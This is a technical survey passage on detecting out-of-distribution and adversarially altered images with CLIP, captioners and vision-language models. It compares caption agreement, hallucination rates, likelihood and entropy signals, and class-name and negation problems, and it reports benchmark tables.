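An attacker can change the pixels of a horse photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference but CLIP labels it "cat". Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, try to recognise such images from how well they match 70 general texts. These texts cover animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants, and are separate from the class names that the attacker targets.

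CLIP computes the image's cosine with each text, and a program condenses the results into 43 numbers. They mainly describe four things:

- How strongly and how evenly the image matches the texts in each category.
- Whether texts with similar meanings have similar cosines with the image.
- How far the cosines are from those of unaltered training images.
- How much the cosines change when the program shifts the image slightly, blurs it or adjusts its contrast.

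For the second of these, the program links each text to the texts closest to it in meaning. If $s_i$ is the image's cosine with text $i$ and $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between texts $i$ and $j$, it computes

$$E(x)=\sum_{i<j}a_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)^2.$$

This value is large when an image matches one text well and a closely related one badly, an unevenness that SimLabel's average misses. A small neural network, trained on clean and altered images, turns the 43 numbers into a score.

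The table shows the AUROC in percent for distinguishing clean from altered CIFAR-10 images. PGD changes the pixels step by step to make CLIP's answer worse, CW also minimizes the total change, and Flow bends the image slightly. In the last column, the attacker also tries to fool the detector.

| Attack | CLIP's top probability | Profile, trained on this attack | Profile, trained only on PGD | Profile, attacker targets the detector |
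|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 90.0 | 98.9 | – | 82.4 |
| CW | 70.4 | 99.6 | 90.4 | 78.6 |
| Flow | 94.0 | 99.9 | 96.6 | 76.9 |

The profile works well even on attacks it was not trained on, but much less well against an attacker who knows about the detector. Its advantage over CLIP's top probability depends on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, with the same type of encoder, the top probability did slightly better on four of the five attacks that Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried.

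The small changes to the image were the most useful addition to the category statistics, raising the AUROC for PGD from 94.7% to 97.8%. They also account for most of the extra computation, because CLIP must process four versions of each image. The full detector takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the top probability.

None of these experiments includes unknown objects. An ordinary photograph of an alpaca might well have a normal profile, since it should match the general texts about animals about as well as photographs of other animals do. A high AUROC for altered images is therefore no evidence that the profile can detect OOD images.

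### Unknown object or altered image?

An altered image of a horse is still ID because it shows a known class, but it can fail the same tests as an image of an alpaca. Suppose the attack makes CLIP choose "cat", while a separate captioner still writes "a horse standing in a field". That caption fits "cat" even less well than the alpaca's caption fits "horse" in the basic test's example. Redrawing the horse as a cat would also change the picture a lot. CLIP's label is wrong for both images, but only the horse has a correct label among the known classes.

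Yang and colleagues based MoodCat, their out-of-distribution detector, on an earlier detector for altered images, which also redrew the image from the class the classifier predicted.

If many alpacas turn up, the developer may want to add "alpaca" to the known classes. Adding a class would not help with altered horses, so someone should instead find out where those images came from.

Generating a new image from the caption can help tell the cases apart. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) does this to detect attacks on models that write text, using several image encoders to compare the generated image with the original. In one test with BLIP-2 as the captioner, the average similarity was 0.67 for clean images and about 0.40 for images altered to produce a particular false caption. The detector was right 93% of the time. A picture of an alpaca with a correct caption should pass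 this test, because the test checks only whether the caption describes the picture.

The following table shows the expected test results if the captioner and the image generator otherwise work properly. "Best caption match" is the maximum version of caption agreement.

| Image | CLIP's label | Animal in the caption | Caption agrees with label | Best caption match | Redrawn from label | Redrawn from caption |
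|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | horse | horse | yes | high | similar | similar |
| Alpaca | horse | alpaca | no | low | different | similar |
| Horse altered to fool CLIP | cat | horse | no | high | different | similar |
| Horse that CLIP mislabels without an attack | cat | horse | no | high | different | similar |
| Horse altered to fool both models | cat | cat | yes | high | different | different |

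The best match between a caption and the known class names distinguishes the alpaca from the horse that only CLIP misclassifies, because the horse's caption still fits a known class. If the attack fools both CLIP and the captioner, the caption agrees with the wrong label, so checking whether they agree doesn't detect the attack. This is most likely when CLIP and the captioner share an image encoder.

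No column separates an attack on CLIP from an ordinary mistake. Checking whether CLIP's answer stays the same when the image is slightly blurred or shifted might do so, since this check helped Vashagh and Razavi-Far recognise images altered by an attack. But they compared those images with clean images in general, not with the clean images that CLIP gets wrong, and CLIP's answers for these may also change with a slight blur or shift.

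## When the caption is wrong

If a captioner doesn't recognise an alpaca, the result depends on what it writes instead. "A horse standing in a field" matches CLIP's label, "horse", so the system accepts the image and records a horse. "A white rug on the grass" is less accurate, but it fits "horse" so badly that the system correctly withholds the label.

Captioners probably fail most often on things that were rare in their training data, and OOD images may show such things. A captioner's accuracy on everyday photographs therefore does not reliably indicate how well the test will work.

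### How false captions change the result

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a caption either agrees with the chosen class or doesn't. When the captioner works properly, captions agree for 90% of ID images and 10% of OOD images. Now let a share $f$ of the captions fail, and let $b$ be the share of those failed captions that agree anyway. If $a$ is the original rate of agreement, the new rate is

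$$a'=(1-f)\,a+f\,b.$$

If 30% of both ID and OOD captions fail, and half of the failed ones agree by chance, the ID agreement rate becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%, and the OOD rate becomes 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 22%. Failures that affect both groups equally shrink the gap, here from 80 points to 56, but can't reverse it.

The result is much worse if the failures are concentrated in the OOD images and the failed captions usually agree with CLIP's label. Suppose the ID captions are as good as before, but 90% of the OOD captions fail because the captioner names a familiar object, and 95% of these failed captions agree with CLIP. The agreement rate for OOD images is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95, or 86.5%, and agreement barely separates them from ID images. If only 2% of the failed captions agree, the rate falls to 2.8%, and the detector does better than it would with a perfect captioner.

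| What happens to the captions | ID captions that agree | OOD captions that agree | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captioner works properly | 90% | 10% | 90.0% |
| 30% of all captions fail, and half of these agree | 78% | 22% | 78.0% |
| 90% of OOD captions fail, and 95% of these agree | 90% | 86.5% | 51.8% |
| 90% of OOD captions fail, and 2% of these agree | 90% | 2.8% | 93.6% |

For a yes-or-no signal like this one, the AUROC is 50% plus half the gap between the agreement rates for in-distribution and OOD images, with ties counting as half. False captions of OOD images lower the AUROC only if they agree more often than true captions would, which here means more than 10% of the time. If false captions agree 95% of the time, the AUROC falls below 50% once about 94% of the OOD captions are false.

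The likely kind of failure depends partly on the class list. A captioner that doesn't know alpacas might write "a sheep", which is fairly harmless when the known classes are "cat", "dog" and "horse". If "sheep" is also a known class, CLIP may well choose it too, and the false caption then matches CLIP's choice. The risk is greatest when the known classes are the everyday objects that dominate the captioner's training data, because almost any familiar name is then a known class.

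### Where false captions come from

Researchers call a false statement in a caption a hallucination. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to noisy training data, heavy reliance on language patterns and poor alignment between images and text, among other causes. In one example, a model describes apples as peaches. This kind of error matters more for caption agreement than a wrong colour or position, because it changes the name of the object.

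Some false objects appear in captions because they usually occur with an object in the picture. A captioner trained on many pictures of saddles on horses may mention a horse when the picture shows only a saddle. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) compares each false object with three groups of objects: those in the picture, those already in the caption, and those that were frequent in training. Any of the three could lead a captioner to name a known class by mistake. In the saddle example, "horse" is associated with both the saddle and the word "stable" earlier in the caption, and horses are also common in training photographs.

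A captioner's learned word associations can also add details that aren't visible in the image. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) gives the example of a captioner that described envelopes as "likely for mailing purposes", probably because the two ideas often appear together in text. That addition wouldn't affect an OOD test, but "a saddle, likely for riding a horse" would if "horse" were a known class.

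Text in the image can also cause errors. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people checked captions from ten models sentence by sentence, and most of the models made more errors on illustrations and images of text than on photographs of buildings or scenery. A captioner can misread a sign, but even a correct reading can mislead the detector. If an alpaca stands next to a sign that advertises horse riding, an accurate caption may contain the word "horse".

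### How often current captioners are wrong

Saito and colleagues used images from COCO and from CC12M, a large collection of web images. They left out sentences whose truth the annotators couldn't determine. The table covers six of the ten captioners.

| Captioner | Sentences per image | False sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.4 | 8.2% |
| Llama 4 | 7.4 | 14.8% |
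| LLaVA-NeXT | 6.9 | 19.1% |
| ShareGPT | 8.8 | 26.6% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But a small error rate per sentence adds up over a long caption. If GPT-5's errors were independent, about 26% of its captions would contain at least one false sentence. The true share is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in difficult images.

Most of these errors would not affect caption agreement. For many of the models, the most common error was a wrong attribute, such as a colour or texture. The caption "a brown horse" still agrees with "horse" even if the horse is black. The first sentence was also less likely to be false than the next few, probably because it describes the picture in general terms. A one-sentence caption that names the main object should therefore be more reliable than the table suggests, at least for ordinary photographs.

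Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, counted objects instead of sentences. They had six open models describe 5,000 COCO photographs and compared the objects in the captions with those that human annotators had marked. Depending on the model, between 15% and 26% of the objects in the captions were not in the picture. The comparison matches words automatically, so it can make errors, such as treating the colour "orange" as the fruit. The researchers removed the worst of these cases.

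Hallucination rates are much higher in specialised fields. On chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) found hallucinations in 62% to 82% of outputs, depending on the model, with about 71% for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. A detector for unfamiliar medical images could therefore get wrong captions more often than right ones, even for images of known conditions.

A captioner doesn't receive the class list, and the effect on accuracy depends on the model. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 were less accurate when they named objects freely than when they chose from a list, while LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL were more accurate without the list. A developer therefore has to measure the effect for each captioner.

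The arithmetic above depends mostly on the values of $f$ and $b$ for OOD images, and none of these rates gives either value. None is specific to unfamiliar objects, and none measures how often a false caption names the same class as CLIP.

### Caption likelihood as a warning sign

At each step, a captioner assigns a probability to every possible next word and chooses one. The caption's log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities of the chosen words. ZOC's training maximises this quantity for human captions.

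If a captioner writes "horse" for an alpaca, it should ideally give the word a lower probability than it would for a real horse. Shalev and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with six captioners, which they trained on COCO and separately on a smaller dataset, Flickr-8K. They collected eight sets of images that they counted as OOD: two of unknown objects, one of cartoon faces, one of random noise, and four of ordinary test images that had been damaged or altered.

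The captions for these images were fluent but often had little to do with the picture. Shalev and colleagues measured this with CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches human captions of the same image. One captioner, Top-Down, scored 1.16 on ordinary COCO images but only 0.09 after heavy JPEG compression, close to the 0.06 scored by words drawn at random.

The table gives the AUROC in percent for separating these images from ordinary COCO images by caption likelihood. Top-Down is an older recurrent network, and ORT is a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. The last column is for GODIN, a detector that uses an image classifier instead of captions.

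| Images | Top-Down | ORT | GODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 96.5 | 98.5 | 96.9 |
| Cartoon faces | 98.0 | 98.6 | 96.3 |
| JPEG compression | 96.1 | 93.1 | 84.9 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 91.1 | 92.4 | 84.3 |
| Cartoon-style photographs | 80.3 | 83.6 | 74.1 |
| Artificial snow | 77.8 | 82.9 | 73.9 |
| Unknown objects, cropped | 75.9 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| Unknown objects in a scene | 73.6 | 76.9 | 70.6 |

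ORT reached 90% over all eight sets, but most of that success comes from images that don't show unknown objects, since the four altered sets are examples of covariate shift. Likelihood was much better at detecting compressed photographs of known objects, such as dogs, than unknown objects, so a detector that rejects every improbable caption would reject many poor-quality in-distribution images. On cropped unknown objects, GODIN did better than either captioner in the table.

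The sets of unknown objects are the closest to the alpaca problem. Shalev and colleagues chose 38 objects because COCO lacked them, including alpacas, camels, dolphins and binoculars. But the list also contains "fork", one of the COCO categories they used to train their classifier. COCO's human captions also mention objects outside its categories, so the captioners had probably learned about others on the list, such as eggs and grapes. The AUROC might have been somewhat higher with only truly unknown objects.

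Detection depended heavily on how the captioner picked its words. The results in the table come from beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial sentences at every step. When Top-Down instead drew each word at random from the ten most probable, its AUROC for unknown objects in a scene fell from 73.6% to 55.5%. Random choice also puts improbable words into captions of familiar images, which makes them harder to distinguish from captions of images with unknown objects.

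Shalev and colleagues also found that only some words help to detect OOD images. Nouns, verbs and adjectives had lower probabilities on OOD images than on ordinary ones, while words such as "the" and "in" had the same average probability on both. Every word also adds a negative term to the log-likelihood, so longer captions get lower likelihoods. Using only the probability of the main noun would avoid both problems, though synonyms could still lower it. A captioner may recognise an animal correctly but divide the probability between "pony" and "horse".

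Likelihood has not become a much better signal with newer models. In Chen, Yang and colleagues' test, it distinguished false objects from real ones with an average AUROC of 70.3%. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible words, reached 71.9%. The word's position in the caption did better, at 79.7%, even though it contains no information about the image. False objects tend to come late in a caption, perhaps because the model infers them from the objects it has already mentioned.

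This result also casts doubt on more elaborate methods. The best of them, which adds up the model's attention to the image as it writes a word, averaged 81.3%, barely better than position. Chen, Yang and colleagues then compared the effect of deleting the sentences before an object, which moves it closer to the start, with the effect of replacing them with uninformative text. For one of the models, position explained about 93% of the drop in this method's score. Such methods would probably help little with a short caption that names its main object in the first few words.

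Saito and colleagues used Llama 4 to compute the likelihood of sentences from other captioners. When they paired each sentence with a random image, the false sentences had higher likelihoods than the true ones, and they saw a similar trend with the correct image. A plausible explanation is that captioners make things up by following common patterns in language, and another model trained on similar text assigns those patterns high probability. *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data* (2026) likewise reports hallucinations in answers that the model gave with high confidence.

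### Comparing several captions of one image

A captioner that is guessing may guess differently the next time. Semantic entropy measures this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If five captions of the alpaca all say "horse", the entropy is 0. If three say "horse", one says "llama" and one says "alpaca", it is 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.61 for five different answers. Unlike likelihood, semantic entropy doesn't increase just because the captioner switches between two phrases with the same meaning, provided that the grouping works.

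Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-o*, change the input as well. They rotate, blur or brighten the image and reword the instruction, each slightly enough that the meaning should stay the same. A language model then groups the answers, and the entropy across the groups measures the uncertainty. With InternVL as the captioner, this method predicted false COCO captions with an AUROC of 65.5%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary semantic entropy and 51.2% for prompting the model for its confidence. An AUROC of 65.5% is better than chance (50%) but still a weak signal.

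On questions about videos, the AUROC rose from 50.6% with two samples to 55.4% with five, then fell to 54.9% with ten, a drop small enough to be chance.

*Uncertainty-o* also compares its method with cycle consistency, which converts an output back into the form of the input and checks whether the two match. *Uncertainty-o* had the higher AUROC, 59.5% to 57.7%. But the test was on image generation. Stable Diffusion generated an image from a text, and the check compared a description of the image with that text. The result doesn't show which method is better at finding false captions, where the cycle would run from image to caption and back to an image.

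A more basic weakness of repeated sampling is that the model can give nearly the same wrong answer every time. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Visual Semantic Entropy* with questions about ambiguous images. For wrong answers, they measured how definite the model's internal representation of the image was. The sampled answers varied, as they should, when the representation was indefinite, but were nearly identical when it was definite. In their illustration, the model calls a bag a "pouch" however often they ask, and the alternatives "bag" and "pocket" appear only after they alter the image slightly.

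Their method therefore adds a little random noise to the image before each of ten answers, without changing the question. It then groups the answers by meaning and measures how far apart the groups are. The table gives the AUROC in percent for predicting wrong answers on AOKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge.

| Model | Average word probability | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy with image noise | Full method |
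|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 61.2 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 50.8 | 73.2 | 77.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 55.6 | 74.6 | 78.8 | 79.8 |

Most of the improvement over semantic entropy comes from the image noise. Rewording the question also makes the answers vary more, but Ta and colleagues found that much of this variation depended on the wording and little on the image. Their method did much worse on VILP, a set in which the question suggests an answer that contradicts the picture. Its AUROC there with Qwen2.5-VL was 65.0%, against 53.5% for semantic entropy. It did better on another set of misleading images, with 82.6% against 72.8% for semantic entropy.

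These tests use questions with short answers, so the figures may not apply to captions, but captioners probably share the weakness. A captioner whose image encoder confuses alpacas with horses will write "horse" for an alpaca every time, and repeated sampling will make the caption look reliable.

Models that reason before they answer can produce contradictory statements within a single response. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, studied four such models on questions about images. In 42% of the cases, the written reasoning contained two incompatible statements about the same thing, such as which way a sign points. Later statements were no more accurate than earlier ones, but the final answer usually followed the later one. A detector could look for such conflicts. If the reasoning labels an animal a llama and then a horse,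 the caption "a horse" is less reliable.

### What to do with an uncertain caption

A detector can abstain by ignoring the caption when an uncertainty score is too high. In the worst case above, 90% of OOD captions are false and 95% of those agree with CLIP's label. An uncertainty score with an AUROC of about 72%, similar to the entropy result from Chen, Yang and colleagues, might flag half of the false captions and 20% of the true ones. Of 100 OOD captions, it would flag 47. About 44 of the remaining 53 would agree with CLIP's label, or 82%, which is hardly better than the 86.5% without abstention.

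The flags themselves are more informative, because they affect 47% of the OOD images and only 20% of the ID images. If the system withholds the label whenever it flags a caption, it accepts 44% of the OOD images and 72% of the ID images, and the AUROC rises from 52% to 64%. But it also rejects more ID images, including the compressed dogs. A more cautious system would use the image score alone for flagged captions. That avoids rejecting the dogs, but near-OOD images such as the alpaca then depend on the image score, which handles them poorly.

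Selecting captions strictly doesn't remove all the errors either. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama 4 rated most accurate, 5.0% of these were still false, down from 8.2% before the selection.

A third option is to pass uncertain captions to a stronger check. In *OmniHallu*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to label each claim in an output as supported, unsupported or undecided, and sent the undecided claims to several larger models. This reduced the use of the larger models by 66% with little loss of accuracy, so it suits a system in which most images are easy.

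Sampling several captions can also improve the agreement score directly, but a majority vote is risky because it makes systematic mistakes look more certain, even though it removes occasional ones. If each caption is false 30% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of three captions are false only 22% of the time. If each is false 90% of the time, as in the worst case, this rises to 97%.

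Counting how many captions agree preserves more information. In the worst case, a single caption agrees for 90% of ID images and 86.5% of OOD images. With five independent captions, all five agree for 59% of ID images and 48% of OOD images, so the gap grows from 3.5 points to about 11. Captions of the same image are not independent, so the real gain is probably much smaller. In tests by Ma and colleagues, taking the most common of three answers raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.3 points. Telling the model that its statements conflicted, without saying which was right, raised it by 1.8 to 6.0 points.

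### Captions from a different model

Sampling the same captioner again can't correct a mistake that its image encoder makes every time, so a captioner whose encoder differs from the classifier's is a better source of independent evidence. There seems to be no direct test of this for caption agreement. The closest evidence is about whole models that check captions, which differ in their training data and language components as well as their encoders.

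Models are bad at finding their own errors. Saito and colleagues asked models to rate caption sentences for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro was the best checker, with an average AUROC of 79.8% over eight captioners, but it reached only 54.2% on its own sentences. GPT-4o averaged 65.9% and got 58.2% on its own. This could be partly because good captioners make subtle errors, since other checkers also did poorly on Gemini's sentences. But GPT-4o also rated its own false sentences higher than Llama 4's, which suggests a bias toward its own output.

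Combining different checkers usually helps. When Saito and colleagues averaged the ratings of GPT-5 mini and a version of Llama 4, the combined rating beat the better of the two on seven of the eight captioners, by 1.7 to 4.5 points. In *OmniHallu*, Yang, Li and colleagues also found that a vote among several models raised their system's score for image descriptions from 77.6 to 83.0 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

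CLIP-style models are poor substitutes for these checkers. BLIP and TripletCLIP, which compare a sentence with an image, had average AUROCs of about 52% in Saito and colleagues' test, close to chance. Many of the caption errors in that test were in small details, and such models may do better when the captioner has named the wrong animal. But if CLIP already gives an alpaca image a high similarity score with "a photo of a horse", it will probably also give a high score to a caption that calls the alpaca a horse.

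Even unrelated models tend to make mistakes on the same images. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used several CLIP-style models to pick out unusual examples of common objects, such as ones in the background or with an odd shape. Ten open and commercial models that generate text then answered yes-or-no questions less accurately about these examples than about ordinary ones. Many of these objects would be ID here because they belong to familiar categories, but the shared errors matter for OOD images too. A captioner with a different encoder will still share some of CLIP's mistakes when the object is small, partly hidden or oddly shaped.

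## When class names or the text encoder are unreliable

Caption agreement can fail even if the captioner correctly writes "an alpaca standing in a field" for every alpaca, because CLIP's text encoder turns the caption and the class name into vectors that may not reflect what the words mean.

### Rewording the class names

Lee and colleagues disturbed the images and the texts separately to see which mattered more. Their detector compares an image with prompts for the known classes and with a few OOD prompts such as "an unrelated object". The score is high when the image matches one known class clearly better than it matches any other prompt.

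The image test added increasing levels of noise or blur to both ID and OOD images. The AUROC hardly changed for most kinds of damage, though salt-and-pepper noise lowered it moderately at high levels. If blur lowers every score by the same amount, the order of the images stays the same, and so does the AUROC. The result therefore doesn't show that a blurred ID image would pass a threshold set with sharp photographs.

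For the text test, the researchers reworded the class prompts with synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures, but kept the OOD prompts unchanged. Detection tended to get worse as the new prompts moved away from the originals in CLIP's text space, sometimes by a lot. The correlation between distance and change in AUROC was about −0.42, so distance accounts for only about 18% of the variation, and a developer can't tell from distance alone whether a new wording will hurt detection.

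Lee and colleagues also conclude that these detectors are vulnerable to "text noise", which they describe as including typos and deliberate manipulation. Their experiment instead varied the length of the OOD prompts and the share of different words in them. Plants were easiest to detect with OOD prompts of moderate length, while longer prompts could make textures harder to detect. These results are further evidence that the detectors are sensitive to wording, but they provide little evidence about the effect of typos.

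None of these tests used generated captions, so extending their results to caption agreement is an inference. It seems reasonable because caption agreement compares captions with class prompts, and the same encoder processes both. For example, if a caption has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with "a photo of a horse" and 0.75 with "a picture showing one horse", a threshold of 0.76 accepts the image with the first prompt and rejects it with the second. Averaging the vectors of several prompts should make the score less dependent on any one of them.

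### Class names that carry little meaning

Some class names cause problems however they are worded. An aircraft dataset may have classes named "737-300" and "737-400", which differ by one digit. If the 737-400 is OOD, even a correct caption such as "a Boeing 737-400 on a runway" would probably have an embedding very close to that of "737-300". For codes like these, searching the caption for the exact string is safer than comparing embeddings by cosine similarity.

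*Cross the Gap* reports results that help distinguish weak class names from difficult images. The first column below gives CLIP's accuracy when it picks a class by name. The second gives its mean average precision when it searches a collection for images similar to a given one, without using names. This score is 100 if all images of the same class rank ahead of the others. Because the two columns use different measures, scores can be compared only within a column.

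| Images | Examples of class names | Accuracy with names (%) | Image search without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | "beagle", "pug" | 87.5 | 30.5 |
| Flowers | "colt's foot", "bird of paradise" | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| Satellite tiles | "annual crop land" | 45.2 | 47.9 |
| Aircraft | "737-300", "DC-10" | 19.1 | 14.5 |

CLIP does badly on aircraft in both columns, so the class names can't be the only cause. Its image encoder groups flowers much better than pets, yet CLIP is 20 points less accurate on flowers than on pets when it has to use the class names. Part of that gap is because there are more kinds of flower to choose from, but CLIP does even worse on the satellite dataset, which has only ten classes. The names are a likely cause for both flowers and satellite images.

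"Bird of paradise" can also mean either a flower or a bird. Radford and colleagues noticed the same problem when they introduced CLIP. ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine, and "boxer" means a dog in a pet dataset but could also mean an athlete. This ambiguity affects caption agreement too. If the only known crane is the bird, an accurate caption of a building site, "a crane beside a half-built tower", may still agree with "crane". Changing the class name to "crane, a type of bird" should help.

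Specialist terms are harder to assess because there seems to be no experiment that changes only the names, from common to scientific, and measures OOD detection. A pathologist's name for a tissue or the Latin name of a beetle is probably rare in internet captions, so CLIP has had little chance to learn it. Adding the common name, where one exists, is an easy precaution.

### Labels finer than the caption

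A caption can be correct but too general to distinguish a known class from an unknown one. For example, "a small brown bird on a branch" describes both a song sparrow, which might be a known class, and a house wren, which might not be. If photographs of the two birds get this same caption and CLIP classifies both as "song sparrow", they get the same agreement score.

*Cross the Gap* used captions as search queries to measure how much detail they lose. A captioner described a photograph, and CLIP searched for other images of the same class using only that description.

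| Query | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph itself | 22.9 | 24.6 |
| Caption from CoCa, trained on web data | 17.6 | 23.6 |
| Caption from CoCa, then fine-tuned on COCO | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The first captioner often gave enough detail to find the right kind of car, but it lost nearly all of that ability after further training on COCO's everyday captions. So a captioner that does well on a COCO benchmark may be a poor choice for telling apart bird species or car models.

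General words harm detection more when they serve as rival labels, as in ZOC. Lee and colleagues added the broad category, such as "a photo of a pet", to the OOD prompts for four datasets of pets, foods, birds and dog breeds, and detection became considerably worse on all four. Their experiment is a controlled test of the problem ZOC had when it gave an espresso the label "coffee".

If the given names are bad, a program can look for better ones. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, do this with unlabelled ID images and the words in WordNet:

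1. The program groups the images by their CLIP vectors.
2. Each image in a group votes for the WordNet word that fits it best.
3. The word with the most votes becomes the group's name, and two groups may end up with the same name.
4. All the words that no group chose become negative labels.

With ImageNet as the known classes and six OOD collections, this gave an average FPR95 of 25.3%. NegLabel did worse, at 35.3%, even with the official class names, using 40,000 negative labels from the same source. The two methods also choose their negative labels differently, so the names may not explain the whole gap. The new names fit the images as CLIP encodes them, but nobody seems to have tested whether they also fit captions better.

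### "No dog in the picture"

An accurate caption may mention a class only to say that it is absent. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on such sentences by having it match each image with the correct one of four descriptions. On a set of everyday photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it named something as missing. Guessing would give 25%.

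CLIP can do so much worse than chance because of how the wrong answers are worded. For a photograph of a dog, the correct description might be "This image does not include a cat" and a wrong one "This image does not include a dog". If the word "not" has almost no effect on the vector, the wrong sentence matches the photograph better because it mentions a dog. Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

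Those questions compare text with images, but the problem also appears when comparing text with text. *Not Just What's There* (2026) plotted CLIP's text vectors for pairs such as "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman". The two vectors in each pair lay close together and far from the other pairs. A two-dimensional plot distorts the distances between vectors with hundreds of dimensions, but Alhamoud and colleagues also found that CLIP-style models treat "a dog" and "no dog" as nearly the same.

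In the three-class system, suppose a photo of an empty field gets the caption "a field with no dog in the picture". If "a dog in a field" has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with "a photo of a dog", the caption with "no dog" might have 0.80. Both are above the threshold of 0.76, so the maximum version of caption agreement accepts the empty field as a known class. Extracting the nouns makes this problem worse, because it deletes "no" and keeps "dog".

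Captioners rarely mention what is missing from an ordinary photograph unless prompted to, but medical reports routinely include statements such as "no evidence of pneumonia". Alhamoud and colleagues tested two medical models on chest X-rays. When the choice changed from two different conditions to one condition and its absence, accuracy fell by 15.8 points for one model and 33.2 for the other. A detector that compares X-ray descriptions with disease names would be very vulnerable to errors with negation.

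Researchers disagree about how far the encoder can be repaired. *Know "No" Better* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on generated sentences and improved its handling of negation without losing general performance. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a direction in CLIP's space that corresponds to negation, and used it to adjust the vectors without fine-tuning. But *SpaceVLM* (2025) argues that a single vector can't represent negation, however much training data there is. This objection has some merit. A picture without a dog can show anything else, so no single point in the space is close to all such pictures.

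For caption agreement, a simpler remedy is to instruct the captioner to mention only what is visible, or to have a program delete phrases such as "with no dog" before encoding the caption. A language model that judges the caption directly should also handle "no dog" much better than cosine similarity does.

Word order is probably a smaller problem. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* suggests that CLIP's text vectors preserve word order when text is compared with text. In many captions the order doesn't matter anyway, since "a dog chasing a horse" and "a horse chasing a dog" both contain known classes. It does matter in phrases such as "dog house" and "house dog", because only the second refers to a dog.

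### Why a class name is an imperfect prototype

MCM treats the text vector of "a photo of a horse" as the vector of a typical horse photograph. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* that the modality gap makes this a poor assumption and that better prompts can't fix the problem.

They first ask what the best prototype would be if one had labelled images. Let $z_i$ be the vector of image $i$, and $\pi_{ik}$ the probability that the best prototypes give to class $k$ for that image. Apart from scaling to length 1, the best prototype for class $k$ is

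$$w_k\propto\sum_{i\,\text{in class }k}(1-\pi_{ik})\,z_i-\sum_{i\,\text{not in class }k}\pi_{ik}\,z_i.$$

The horse prototype is therefore a sum of horse photographs, minus some of whatever gets mistaken for a horse. It contains only image vectors, so it lies in the space that they span. A text vector $r_k$ may point partly out of that space. If $P$ stands for projection onto it, then

$$\|r_k-w_k\|^2\ge 2\big(1-\|Pr_k\|\big).$$

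When the part of the text vector inside the space has length 0.9, for example, its cosine with the best prototype can't exceed 0.9.

This proof can't establish the case against text prototypes, which has to rest on experiments. The vectors in the main experiments have 512 dimensions, so once 512 images have linearly independent vectors, they span the whole space, nothing lies outside it, and the bound is zero. Besides, a component orthogonal to every image vector adds nothing to the dot product with any of those images. It can lower one class's scores relative to another's, but it can't pull a class towards the wrong images.

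Hu and colleagues' correction begins with the text vectors and moves them as test images arrive. For an image with vector $z$, let $P_k$ be the probability that CLIP gives class $k$ using the original text vectors, and $q_k$ the probability from the current prototypes at a higher temperature. Each prototype changes by a multiple of

$$(P_k-q_k)\,z$$

and the program then scales it back to length 1. For the horse photograph in the first example, with cosines of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.28, $P$ for "horse" is almost 1 and $q$ is about 0.73. The horse prototype moves towards the photograph, and those for "cat" and "dog" move away.

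The full version does the same with NegLabel's 10,000 negative labels. It updates the known classes only when NegLabel's score is at least 0.95, and the negative labels only when the score is at most 0.05. The table gives results for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the four older OOD collections. AdaNeg is an earlier detector that also learns from the test images, but it adjusts only the negative labels.

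| Detector | FPR95, plants | FPR95, Places | FPR95, average | AUROC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.20 | 46.20 | 43.93 | 90.82 |
| Corrected prototypes, class names only | 7.45 | 44.17 | 30.48 | 92.13 |
| NegLabel | 1.91 | 35.59 | 25.40 | 94.21 |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 0.59 | 34.34 | 18.92 | 96.66 |
| Corrected prototypes with negative labels | 0.50 | 28.55 | 12.79 | 97.75 |

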